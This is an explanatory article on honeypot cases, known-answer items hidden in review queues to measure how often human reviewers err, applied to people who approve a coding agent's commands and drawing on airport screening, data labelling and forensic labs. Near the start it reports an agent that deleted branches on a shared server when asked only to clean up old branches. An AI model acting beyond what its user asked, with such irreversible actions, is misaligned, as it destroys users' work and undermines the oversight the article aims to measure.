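# Honeypot cases: measuring how often human reviewers err, and giving reviewers their own accuracy data

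## What a honeypot case is and why reviewers need to be measured

A honeypot case is a case with a known correct answer, placed unannounced in a reviewer's queue so that it looks like ordinary work. Whoever planted it can score the reviewer's decision, which is often impossible for real cases. Airports use honeypot cases to test baggage screeners, data-labelling companies use them to test their workers, and researchers and AI companies have begun to try them on people who check what AI systems do. The results give an estimate of how often a human reviewer errs, which few organisations have.

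### A queue of commands and its log

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It uses a language model to write software, run commands and change files on the computer where it runs. Under manual approval, it shows the developer a prompt to approve or reject such an action before taking it. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions in a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since August 2026, new sessions on several plans start in a mode where an automated classifier does most of this checking, though Anthropic still recommends that developers personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

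Most of the commands are harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that was not, adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Suppose this command comes up for approval late in the afternoon and the developer approves it.

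If the organisation has logging switched on, it now has two entries. According to Anthropic's documentation for administrators, the entry for a permission decision records the time, the tool, the word "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision, such as a one-off yes from the user or a standing rule that let the command through without a prompt. Administrators can add the full text of the command. The second entry is written after the command has run and has a field for success. For the deleted branches, that field would presumably read "true", since the deletion went through as ordered. Neither entry has a field for whether the developer was right to approve, and it is hard to see how either could, because the logging software has no correct answer to compare the decision with. Rejections also need careful interpretation, because the log counts a prompt dismissed without an answer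 as a rejection.

The errors that come to light through their consequences are an unrepresentative sample of the errors reviewers make. If a reviewer wrongly approves a command that deletes a database, somebody will eventually notice. But as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a command that reads a file of passwords can expose them without leaving any trace in the finished code, so a later review of the code would not find the error. Wrong rejections are even harder to discover, because nobody sees what the blocked command would have done.

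Wu and colleagues also surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. These are self-reports from a sample that was not intended to be representative. The survey also doesn't measure how often reviewers err, because an approval given without close review may still be correct. Measuring that requires adding commands with known correct answers to the review queue.

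A honeypot case tests the human reviewer. Network engineers also use "honeypot" for a decoy computer that attracts intruders, and AI researchers use it for tests designed to elicit misbehavior from a model.

### The four outcomes of a review

A reviewer can approve or reject a command, and either decision can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives invented counts of each outcome for a reviewer who has decided on 1,000 commands.

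| | Should be approved | Should be rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves** | 962 (correct approvals) | 8 (misses) | 970 |
| **Reviewer rejects** | 18 (false rejections) | 12 (correct rejections) | 30 |
| **Total** | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from it:

- The **approval rate** is the share of all reviewed cases that the reviewer approves: 970 / 1,000 = 97%.
- The **miss rate** is the share of cases that should be rejected which the reviewer approves: 8 / 20 = 40%.
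- The **false rejection rate** is the share of sound cases which the reviewer rejects: 18 / 980, or about 1.8%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of cases in the queue that should be rejected: 20 / 1,000 = 2%.

The approval rate is a mixture of the other three:

approval rate = prevalence × miss rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false rejection rate)

With the invented counts, this comes to 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.982, or 0.97. The log from the previous section gives only the left-hand side of this equation. An organisation can fill in the right-hand column of the table (970 and 30) from the log, but it has to guess the counts inside the table. Even if it knew that exactly 20 of the 1,000 commands were bad, the 30 rejections might include all 20 or none, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

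Honeypot cases make it possible to estimate the inner cells because the person who plants them decides which column they belong to. Reviewers' answers on planted cases that deserve rejection provide an estimate of the miss rate, and their answers on planted cases known to be sound provide an estimate of the false rejection rate. Honeypots can't be used to estimate prevalence, because whoever plants them chooses how many are bad. The share of cases in the queue that are honeypots is the *seeding rate*, and the share of honeypots that the reviewer answers wrongly is the *honeypot error rate*. When the queue contains both kinds, it is best to report misses and false rejections separately, because a combined figure would change with the mix of planted cases even if the reviewer worked the same way.

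A miss rate measures only part of what makes oversight effective. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A fair honeypot case contains an error that a competent reviewer could find with the information on the screen, so it tests the overseer's ability to spot errors but assumes the errors are detectable. If the real errors in a queue can't be detected from the prompt, a reviewer can score perfectly on honeypots and still miss every real error.

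### Two senses of calibration

Calibration usually means how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated reviewer is correct in about nine in ten of the decisions they make with 90% confidence. Calibration describes one person's judgement, and reviewers can be badly calibrated without noticing.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They left the defect in place in 43 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution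 met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, mean confidence was 4.12 where the defect remained and 4.30 where the participant had dealt with it.

A five-point rating is not a probability, so these ratings cannot strictly measure how overconfident anyone was. The study was also small, its participants were mostly intermediate programmers, and the researchers had designed the defects to pass the checks. But it does show fairly clearly that the ratings hardly differed between success and failure. An organisation may therefore learn very little about quality by asking its reviewers how sure they are.

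The other sense of calibration concerns the people who rely on the review. An organisation shows how much it trusts its reviewers by what it does, for instance by letting an agent work on live systems because a person approves each command, or by dropping other safeguards for the same reason. *Miscalibrated review* is review whose approvals people trust more than the reviewers' measured accuracy warrants. The reviewer in the table stops 12 out of 20 bad commands. A manager who knows this, keeps backups and restricts what the agent can reach is well calibrated, even though the reviewer is mediocre. If the same manager assumes the reviewer will stop practically every bad command, the review is miscalibrated, and hiring a slightly better reviewer would not fix that.

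A reviewer may know that they are guessing by the end of a shift, while the company's auditors still count every decision as a safeguard. The reviewer's score on honeypot cases can go both to the reviewer, to compare with their own confidence, and to the people who decide how much to rely on the review.

### Where the technique comes from

The idea of planting known cases is older than the computers that now make it easy. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for submarines proved surprisingly fallible, and psychologists began to study systematically how well people keep watch for rare events. In 1964 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient. The aim he mentions is to improve performance, which is separate from measuring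 it. The same planted signal can serve both aims, and much of the later argument over such tests comes from how many purposes one planted case can serve.

Airports adopted the method as threat image projection (TIP), which inserts images of prohibited items into X-ray images of real bags to test screeners at work. In data labelling, people tag images or text used to train machine-learning systems. Companies hide test questions with known answers among the paid ones, then use the results to check the quality of the labels and often to drop careless workers.

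Oversight of AI agents is the newest setting for honeypot cases. In the experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, 143 of 1,053 paid testers caught a dangerous command that replaced one of their ordinary prompts. The same month, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposed planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. The paper calls these errors canaries and distinguishes them from canaries that test the agent itself, such as an instruction to summarise a file that someone has deliberately deleted.

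### What current rules require of overseers

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. The consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers (the companies that supply these systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

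None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, delayed the start. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside both groups.

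Article 14 contains no duty to measure how often overseers catch errors. The abilities it lists all describe what the overseer is in a position to do, although one could argue that oversight is not "effective" unless somebody has evidence of its effect. Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection if overseers do not know how strongly it affects their own decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act divides responsibility for mitigating the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. This creates a practical difficulty, because the provider must enable awareness, while the deployer usually employs the reviewers and runs the queue where honeypot cases would have to go.

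British guidance comes closer to measurement. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" as one way to make sure that a reviewer's input is meaningful. The organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to test whether the reviewer will disagree with the AI. Whether the input is meaningful matters legally. In its work on automated recruitment, the ICO considered a manager who rubber-stamped the rejection of every candidate that a system had marked red, and it treated those rejections as solely automated decisions.

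### The argument that presence is not enough

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the presence of a human overseer "does not entail reliable oversight". An agent's overseer is usually also its user, who wants the job finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Requests for approval come so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Automation bias also makes people pay less attention.

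Mitchell and colleagues then make a stronger claim, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". They argue that oversight makes people less able to oversee, because as a machine takes over more of the work, the human operator loses the practice and the grasp of the situation needed to step in. Oversight may also make the system worse. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, a tired reviewer's approvals will reward output that is easy to approve without careful checking.

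The stronger claim, that AI use erodes skill, has less support than the point about attention, which is backed by decades of research on automation. The evidence on skill is newer and includes self-reports and an early brain-recording study of people writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt in time.

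The case for measuring reviewers holds whichever side is right, because a person's presence at the prompt does not show that the person catches errors. Running honeypot cases over several months could also help settle the dispute for a given workplace. As long as the planted errors stay equally hard, the miss rate should rise if the work is wearing reviewers down and fall if they are adapting.

Mitchell and colleagues treat a missed canary as direct evidence of degraded judgement, and they suggest that the deployer give the reviewer a break, rotate them to other work or retrain them. They list the method under behavioural monitoring, which they describe as a form of workplace surveillance. They warn that employers may reuse the data for performance evaluation and that such measures are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason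 to aim at it.

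## How honeypot cases are made and placed in the queue

A honeypot case needs a known answer and has to look like an ordinary case. These requirements are hard to meet together because the cases whose answers people can be surest of are usually ones they made up, and those tend to look artificial.

### Choosing the error and fixing the answer

The designer starts with an error that reviewers ought to catch. For a coding agent, the incident log is a sensible place to find one. The branch deletion described earlier is an example of an agent doing more than its user asked, and a test of that type of error would need several such commands, some blatant and some subtle. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe a similar library of bomb images for airport screening of suitcases that travel in the aircraft's hold.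 Police experts chose 64 improvised explosive devices to represent the different kinds, and each device appeared in eight bags of varying difficulty, as rated by eight screening experts.

Before any reviewer sees the case, the designer writes down which response will count as right. This definition determines which mistakes are counted. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, has slipped fabricated cases into its analysts' work since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts had completed 901 of them by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily. In one drug case, though, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint processing, and going ahead with the drug analysis voided that request. The laboratory added a third check as a result, but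 the mistake did not lower the score because a drug case counted as satisfactory if the analyst reported the expected substance.

### Three sources of cases

A designer can reuse a past case whose correct answer has since become known, insert a fault into a real case, or invent a case entirely.

| Source | Where the answer comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past case | Later events, or experts who worked through the case again | Only errors that somebody noticed are available, and reviewers may remember the case |
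| Real case with an inserted fault | The designer put the fault there | The fault may not fit its surroundings, and the rest of the case may contain real faults |
| Invented case | The designer decided everything | Every detail is another chance to look wrong |

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) published *FindTheFlaws*, a group of datasets containing questions, long worked answers, and experts' notes on what is wrong with the flawed answers. They built it for research on how weaker judges can check stronger AI systems, but an organisation could use similar material to test its own reviewers of AI output.

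The medical dataset consists of past cases, 319 exam questions that a version of GPT-4 had answered. It got 255 of them wrong according to the exam's answer key, so the errors are ones a model really made. The extended version of the paper, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), reports that two clinicians worked through each question without seeing the key, spending a median of 29 minutes on it. On 97 questions, neither clinician reached the key's answer. Those questions may have been hard, the key may have been wrong, or the mostly UK-based doctors may have followed different standards from the American exam. The researchers marked all 97 as unreliable, which left 222. Experts can therefore spend a long time on a past case without establishing the correct answer.

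For a set of problems in mathematics, science and finance, the team started from 187 solutions written by experts, had a language model add an error to each, and checked and revised the results by hand. They kept only 95 problems. In four of those, the corrupted solution still ended in the right answer by coincidence, so a reviewer who checked only the final result would have had some reason to approve it. Errors inserted into computer programs can be checked more reliably. The researchers had GPT-4 add a subtle bug to working programs, ran each one against the original tests, and kept only those where the tests confirmed the bug.

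Recchia and colleagues concede that inserted flaws are partly artificial, and that the mix of flaws may differ from what a deceptive model would produce. The measured miss rate therefore applies only to the flaws someone thought to insert.

The Houston laboratory invents its cases almost entirely. Staff take a suspect's name and birth date from a fake-name website and an address from an online map. For drink-driving cases, they buy vials of blood with a known alcohol concentration. This lets them control the correct answer, but they also have to fake the rest of the case.

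For people who approve an agent's commands, the best default honeypot is probably a real session with one faulty command inserted. The files, the user's request and the agent's earlier steps are all real, so the designer only has to make up that command.

### Why sound cases belong in the mix

If a designer plants 20 dangerous commands and nothing else, a careful reviewer who catches all 20 has a miss rate of 0%, but so does a reviewer who rejects everything in the queue. If the designer also plants 20 commands known to be safe, the reviewer who rejects everything has a false rejection rate of 100%.

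Few reviewers reject everything, but some raise alarms much more readily than others. Among the 333 cabin-baggage screeners Hofer and Schwaninger studied, the alarm rate when the system had projected nothing ranged from 0% to 19%. A screener who raises the alarm on nearly one bag in five will probably catch more planted knives than an equally sharp-eyed colleague who rarely does, so comparing the two on planted knives alone would reward frequent alarms.

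Counting every alarm on an ordinary bag as a false alarm can work as long as real threats are extremely rare, although a screener who finds a real weapon is then recorded as having made an error. The method would work much worse for agent commands if bad ones are more common. In the previous section's invented table, where 2% of commands were bad, it would count 30 false rejections, but 12 of those rejections were correct.

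Including sound cases also helps with disguise, because if every planted case is faulty, a reviewer who recognises one knows the answer without examining it. Sound honeypots should therefore be made by the same process as faulty ones. The hold-baggage library contained every bag both with and without its bomb. The graduate-level science questions in *FindTheFlaws* come with one sound and one flawed solution, and a model wrote the first draft of both. Each reviewer should see only one version, since comparing the two would reveal the fault.

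Certifying a case as sound is often harder than making a faulty one, because it requires ruling out every fault. For the programming problems in the extended version of *FindTheFlaws*, expert annotators found something wrong with 323 of 648 written arguments that had reached the correct verdict on a program.

### Placing the case and handling the decision

Before the Houston laboratory planted any items, its quality staff studied how police officers package evidence, word their requests and describe offences. Planted items now pass through the police property room and get the same barcodes as real ones. Several officers have agreed to let the laboratory submit requests in their names, and staff warn the officer each time in case an analyst calls with a question. A planted command needs similar care. It should name files that exist in the project, follow plausibly from the user's request,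 and appear after about as long as the agent normally takes.

Honeypots should appear at random times and go to randomly chosen reviewers. If the designer plants them only in the morning, the results won't measure how accurate reviewers are when they are tired in the afternoon. Appen, a data-labelling company, inserts its pre-labelled test questions at random throughout a job. A fixed quota is easier to administer, but a reviewer who knows that each batch contains three honeypots can relax after spotting the third. Randomizing separately for every case avoids this, but gives some reviewers more honeypots than others.

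When the reviewer decides, the system records the decision and ideally also the reason. Without the reason, the log would count it as a catch when someone rejects a dangerous command because of a harmless oddity in its formatting. Recchia and colleagues found that a language model's ability to detect flawed work doesn't always match its ability to identify the flaw. GPT-4o was roughly as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. An organisation that wants reasons should ask for them on all rejections, because a question that appears only after planted cases would reveal which cases were planted.

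The decision on a planted case must have no real consequences. For a planted command, the software can intercept the approval before anything runs. The agent still needs a result to continue, so the simplest approach is to reveal the test at that point and show the reviewer the original command again. Administrators should also remove planted decisions from the ordinary approval log and from any data used to train the agent.

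Fingerprints from a planted forensic case could end up in a national police database. To prevent this, the Houston laboratory presents its planted fingerprint cases as burglaries, car thefts and similar offences, because its examiners search prints from such offences only in the local database. That database includes records for five fictitious people, with fingerprints that belong to laboratory staff. A comparison with an internal list keeps planted DNA profiles out of the national DNA database.

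### What to tell the reviewer, and when to retire a case

An organisation can announce that it uses honeypot cases without revealing which cases they are. Houston's analysts know about the programme, and any analyst who spots a planted case and explains how they recognised it gets a gift card. These explanations help the quality staff make planted cases harder to recognise.

The argument for hiding individual cases is that people work differently when they know they are being tested. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, declared tests differ from routine casework in packaging, paperwork and distribution, which may inflate accuracy. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study that compared the two kinds of test directly by sending laboratories both declared and disguised samples. The laboratories made both false positive and false negative errors more often on the disguised samples.

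Openly marked cases can still be useful for teaching. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports an experiment in which online workers drew boxes around objects in images. Of the standard quality measures the researchers tried, only visible test questions with periodic feedback on accuracy improved the work. An organisation should therefore hide its test cases if it wants to measure an error rate, but may do better to label them if it mainly wants to train people.

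Once a reviewer has learned the answer to a case, it can no longer test that reviewer, and soon it can't test colleagues either if they talk. Cases also go out of date. A command that was dangerous last year may be harmless after a change to the permissions system, and a designer who doesn't recheck the library from time to time will end up marking correct decisions as errors.

### Threat image projection and Qure.ai's batches

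Threat image projection (TIP) puts most of this procedure into the X-ray machine. For cabin baggage, it works as follows:

1. The screener logs in with a personal identifier, which ties each result to one person.
2. On a small share of bags, the system picks a gun, knife or bomb from its library and projects it into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, at a random position.
3. The screener presses a button to report a threat, or lets the time limit pass.
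4. A message appears at once. If there was a projected item, the message reports whether the screener caught it and appears together with the image. If the screener raised an alarm and there was no projection, the message says so.
5. The screener clears the message and inspects the bag again without the projected item, since a real bag may contain a real threat as well.

Screeners of hold baggage often sit where they can't see the luggage, so the system can show them a complete prepared image of a bag that isn't there. Hofer and Schwaninger used one test image for every 50 bags (about 2%) in their cabin study and one for every 30 (about 3%) in their hold study.

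The law requires much of this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the British version as of January 2023, forbids any sign that a projection is coming or has happened until the message appears. The percentage of projections must be adjustable, and threats must appear evenly across the image. The system must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. For prepared images of whole bags, the library must be large enough that a screener can reasonably expect not to see the same image again within 12 months.

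Qure.ai, a health AI company, applies the idea to data labelling. Its annotators transcribe calls to a health hotline in Mozambique, translate them into English and extract facts such as symptoms and places. In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, Khan explains that an annotator claims a batch of 30 recordings, of which 3 are hidden tests that doctors, administrators or the most senior annotator have already done. The system scores these tests afterwards, using a separate measure for each task because two good translations of a sentence may share almost no words, and adds the result to the annotator's running average. If the scoring service fails, the system marks the score as ungradable instead of recording a zero.

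| | TIP, cabin baggage | TIP, hold baggage | Qure.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeding rate** | About 2% | About 3% | 10% |
| **Planted material** | Threat projected into a real bag | Complete prepared image | Recording that trusted staff have already annotated |
| **Sound cases** | None with a known answer | Half of the test images | Not applicable, as annotators write answers instead of approving them |
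| **Feedback** | Immediate, on each case | Immediate, on each case | Afterwards, as a running average |

The seeding rates differ widely, and so do the volumes of work. A screener who inspects 1,000 bags at a 2% rate sees about 20 planted items. A Qure.ai annotator can claim at most two batches a day, which contain six hidden tests in total. Qure.ai's 10% rate is expensive because the company pays annotators by the batch and already has the answers for a tenth of the recordings in each one. A lower rate would take much longer to produce a usable score, because the precision of an error rate depends on the number of honeypots and hardly at all on their share of the queue.

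Immediate feedback lets a screener connect the message with the image still on the screen, which is valuable because real threats almost never turn up. It also uses up cases quickly. Qure.ai's delayed scores reveal less about which recordings were tests, and annotators get more specific feedback from written comments on the other 27 recordings.

### Cases that look planted or are too easy

Software that inserts a threat item into an X-ray image of a passenger's bag does not always produce a realistic result. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners at a European airport to rate 600 threat image projection (TIP) images from the airport's own machines. At least 12 screeners rated each image on seven-point scales. The researchers deliberately included more missed images than usual and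 corrected the percentages for this.

The screeners rated 24% of the images as showing an artefact, such as a gun that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe or a bomb floating at an odd angle above a laptop. They rated 26% as showing an unrealistic scenario, such as a weapon lying where no attacker would hide it. In all, 34% had at least one of these problems. They affected 65% of images with a threat projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of images with a threat projected onto a bag.

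It is hard to know how many of these a screener would notice at work. The participants had just spent an hour learning about artefacts, and when asked about images in general, they said only 14% looked artificial. On the other hand, they could report only what they consciously noticed, and most screeners have rarely seen a real bomb on an X-ray. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that TIP remains useful but probably overestimates how many real threats screeners would catch. They recommend projecting more threats onto bags and fewer onto trays, but keeping some on trays so that screeners still look there.

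Even a realistic case may be too easy. The screeners at that airport caught 88% of TIP images overall. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin study, which used the standard library, hit rates were high and similar, apparently because most screeners had reached their ceiling before the study began, after several weeks of practice with the same images. Such a test can identify a screener who has stopped looking, but it is little use for measuring differences between the others. The harder hold-baggage library produced lower hit rates and a much wider spread.

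For half of its programming problems, *FindTheFlaws* uses bugs that GPT-4 had failed to find when asked to look for them. This is a good way to get difficult cases, but a miss rate measured only on such bugs would exaggerate how often reviewers miss ordinary ones. A designer is better off including cases with a range of difficulty and reporting the miss rate for each level.

Reviewers also recognise honeypot cases from details that have nothing to do with the error. Hundl and colleagues report that Houston's analysts discovered 51 of the 901 completed cases, or about 6%. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. Test kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together. Two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same drug sample and noticed their readings were almost identical. A firearms examiner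 correctly suspected a gun because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. The 51 cases include only discoveries that analysts reported, so the true number may be higher.

### When the answer key is wrong or disputed

A mistake in preparing a case can make its answer key wrong. Houston's quality staff once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs, but the key listed only cocaine. If scoring had been automatic, with no appeal, the analyst's result would have counted as an error.

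Answer keys based on someone's judgement raise a harder problem, because a reviewer who disagrees with the key may have a reasonable opinion. In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) tested how often such disagreements are reasonable in legal work. In a 2009 research exercise, law students and contract lawyers had coded about 49,000 documents as relevant or irrelevant to mock requests for evidence. Participating teams appealed against 2,976 of the decisions, and senior lawyers overturned 89% of these. Grossman and Cormack then read samples of the documents whose coding was overturned and asked whether a reasonable person could have defended either answer.

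In nearly 90% of the sample, the senior lawyer was clearly right and the first reviewer clearly wrong, although the researchers had expected mostly borderline cases. One contract lawyer, for example, had marked an email about shredding as irrelevant to a request concerning the destruction of documents. About 5% of the documents were arguable, and in about another 5% the senior lawyer was clearly wrong.

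One senior lawyer also reviewed ten of her own decisions again, without being told what she had decided. She contradicted herself on three and called two arguable. These were the ten decisions that the second reader had questioned, so three in ten is not her general error rate. Because the lawyer was Grossman and the second reader was Cormack, neither was an independent judge of the exercise. Still, the result is a fairly strong reason not to score reviewers against the unchecked verdict of one expert, however senior.

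Even a few wrong keys matter when reviewers are accurate. If 5 out of 100 keys are wrong, a reviewer who gets every case right will appear to have made five errors. A second expert should answer each case without seeing the key, and the designer should drop any case on which the two still disagree after discussion. Cases where otherwise accurate reviewers repeatedly disagree with the key are also worth re-examining.

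Qure.ai freezes a copy of the answer key when a recording enters a batch, so that later edits can't silently change an old score. This is fair to annotators as long as the frozen key is right. If it is wrong, it is better to void the score and tell the annotator why.

The branch deletion would fail a second expert's check, because it is unclear whether the user wanted the agent to delete the copies on the shared server. To turn it into a honeypot case, the designer would have to make the request explicit, for instance by having the user mention only the branches on their own machine.

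## How answers to honeypot cases become an error rate

Suppose a developer has reviewed 20 faulty honeypot commands over several weeks and approved six of them. The estimated miss rate is 6 / 20, or 30%. The developer could well have missed three or nine of another 20 commands of the same difficulty, so the estimate needs a margin of error before anyone acts on it.

### The margin of error around 30%

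The usual way to express this margin is a 95% confidence interval. The method behind such an interval produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of the samples one might draw. The textbook version, called the Wald interval, adds 1.96 standard errors to the observed rate and subtracts the same amount, which here gives 10% to 50%. But Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the Wald interval contains the true rate much less dependably than textbooks suggest. One of the two alternatives they recommend for small samples is the Wilson interval:

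(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed miss rate, n is the number of honeypots, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 15% to 52%. Six misses in 20 would not be surprising at any true miss rate in this range, so the developer may be approving anywhere from one in seven bad commands to one in two.

More honeypots narrow the interval, but halving its width takes roughly four times as many. With 30 misses in 100 honeypots, the interval runs from 22% to 40%, and with 120 misses in 400, it runs from 26% to 35%.

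The interval also accounts only for chance in which cases the developer got and how they answered them. Wrong answer keys and unrealistic cases add errors that the formula leaves out, and these don't shrink as the number of honeypots grows.

### What a perfect score still allows

If a colleague catches all 20, the Wald interval for their error rate runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 correct answers can't prove that the colleague never errs.

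The rule of three, as *Missing data as data* states it, is that if an event never occurs in n observations, the 95% interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. For a reviewer who misses none of 20 honeypots, the upper limit is 3/20, or 15%. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 14% catches any one faulty command with probability 0.86, and all 20 with probability 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score would be very unlikely at miss rates much above 14%, but lower rates remain plausible.

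*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* reserves the rule of three for samples larger than 30. At 20 cases, the rule gives an upper limit of 15% instead of the exact 13.9%, but the difference hardly matters here.

By the same rule, an organisation can support a claim that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of bad commands if the reviewer catches about 60 faulty honeypots in a row. A claim of fewer than 1% requires about 300. At three faulty honeypots a day, these take 20 and 100 working days respectively.

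### A team's rate and one person's rate

An organisation deciding how far to rely on review mostly needs the whole team's miss rate, which it can estimate much sooner than each reviewer's. If ten developers each review 20 faulty honeypots and together miss 40 of the 200, the team's estimated miss rate is 20%, with a Wilson interval of 15% to 26%.

This calculation treats the 200 answers as independent. If all ten developers saw the same 20 commands, a single obscure command could add ten misses, and the real margin of error would be wider. Using many different commands and showing each one to only a few people is therefore a better way to measure a team. The team's rate should also weight each developer's miss rate by their share of approvals, so the miss rate of someone who handles half of all approvals counts for half.

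Individual scores from so few cases are unreliable. Suppose all ten developers have a true miss rate of 20%. There is still about an 89% chance that at least one of them will miss six or more of 20 honeypots, and about a 50% chance that at least one will miss at most one honeypot. A manager who ranked this team would very likely find someone who looked poor, and quite possibly someone who looked excellent, even though all ten were equally accurate.

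*Partial pooling* reduces this problem by pulling each individual estimate towards the team's average, and pulling hardest where the individual has answered few cases. A simple version adds some imaginary cases to each person's record and assumes that the person missed them at the team's rate:

pooled miss rate = (misses + C × team miss rate) / (honeypots + C)

C is the number of imaginary cases. Take a team rate of 20% and a C of 40, which adds eight imaginary misses to every record:

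| Misses / honeypots | Raw miss rate | Pooled miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 / 20 | 30% | 23% |
| 0 / 20 | 0% | 13% |
| 60 / 200 | 30% | 28% |

Both developers missed 30% of their cases. The estimated error rate stays close to 30% for the developer who missed 60 of 200, because 200 answers are fairly good evidence, but it moves most of the way to the average for the developer who missed six of 20.

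C should be large if the reviewers' true error rates are nearly the same, because an unusual score is then probably luck, and small if some reviewers are far better than others. With a sensible C, pooled estimates are closer to the true rates than unpooled ones, on average across the team.

Pooled estimates can still be wrong about a particular person. A reviewer who is much worse than everyone else will look better than they are until enough answers accumulate. Pooling also requires a suitable group, since it makes little sense to pull a new recruit's estimate towards the average of people with ten years' experience. Anyone who reports a pooled figure should show the raw counts beside it so that the reviewer can check them.

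### Skill and readiness to reject

A reviewer's miss rate depends on both *sensitivity*, which is how well the reviewer can tell bad cases from sound ones, and the *decision threshold*, which is how suspicious a case must look before the reviewer rejects it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two.

The theory assumes that a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each command. In this example, suspicion averages 0 for sound commands and 2 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so the two groups overlap. A reviewer rejects every command that raises their suspicion above a threshold. The table compares two invented reviewers who can tell sound commands from faulty ones equally well but have different thresholds.

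| | Threshold | Hit rate (faulty commands rejected) | Miss rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient reviewer** | 1.5 | 69% | 31% | 7% |
| **Strict reviewer** | 0.5 | 93% | 7% | 31% |

On faulty honeypots alone, the strict reviewer looks more than four times as good. But in a queue with 980 sound commands, the strict reviewer would wrongly reject about 300 of them and the lenient reviewer about 65. The standard measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), shows that their skill is the same:

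d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. For the lenient reviewer, d′ is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, and for the strict reviewer it is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.

Teaching the lenient reviewer to recognise dangerous commands would not address the difference between the two reviewers, because the lenient one already recognises them as well as the strict one does. The reviewers need to agree on how much suspicion justifies a rejection, which depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a needless interruption.

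Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening* that, on the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many airport screeners began to judge bags dangerous at the slightest uncertainty. Such a change raises both the hit rate and false alarms without making screeners any better at recognising bombs. In their tests of 62 participants, the hit rate and d′ correlated at between 0.74 and 0.78, so the two measures share much of the same information but would rank some people quite differently.

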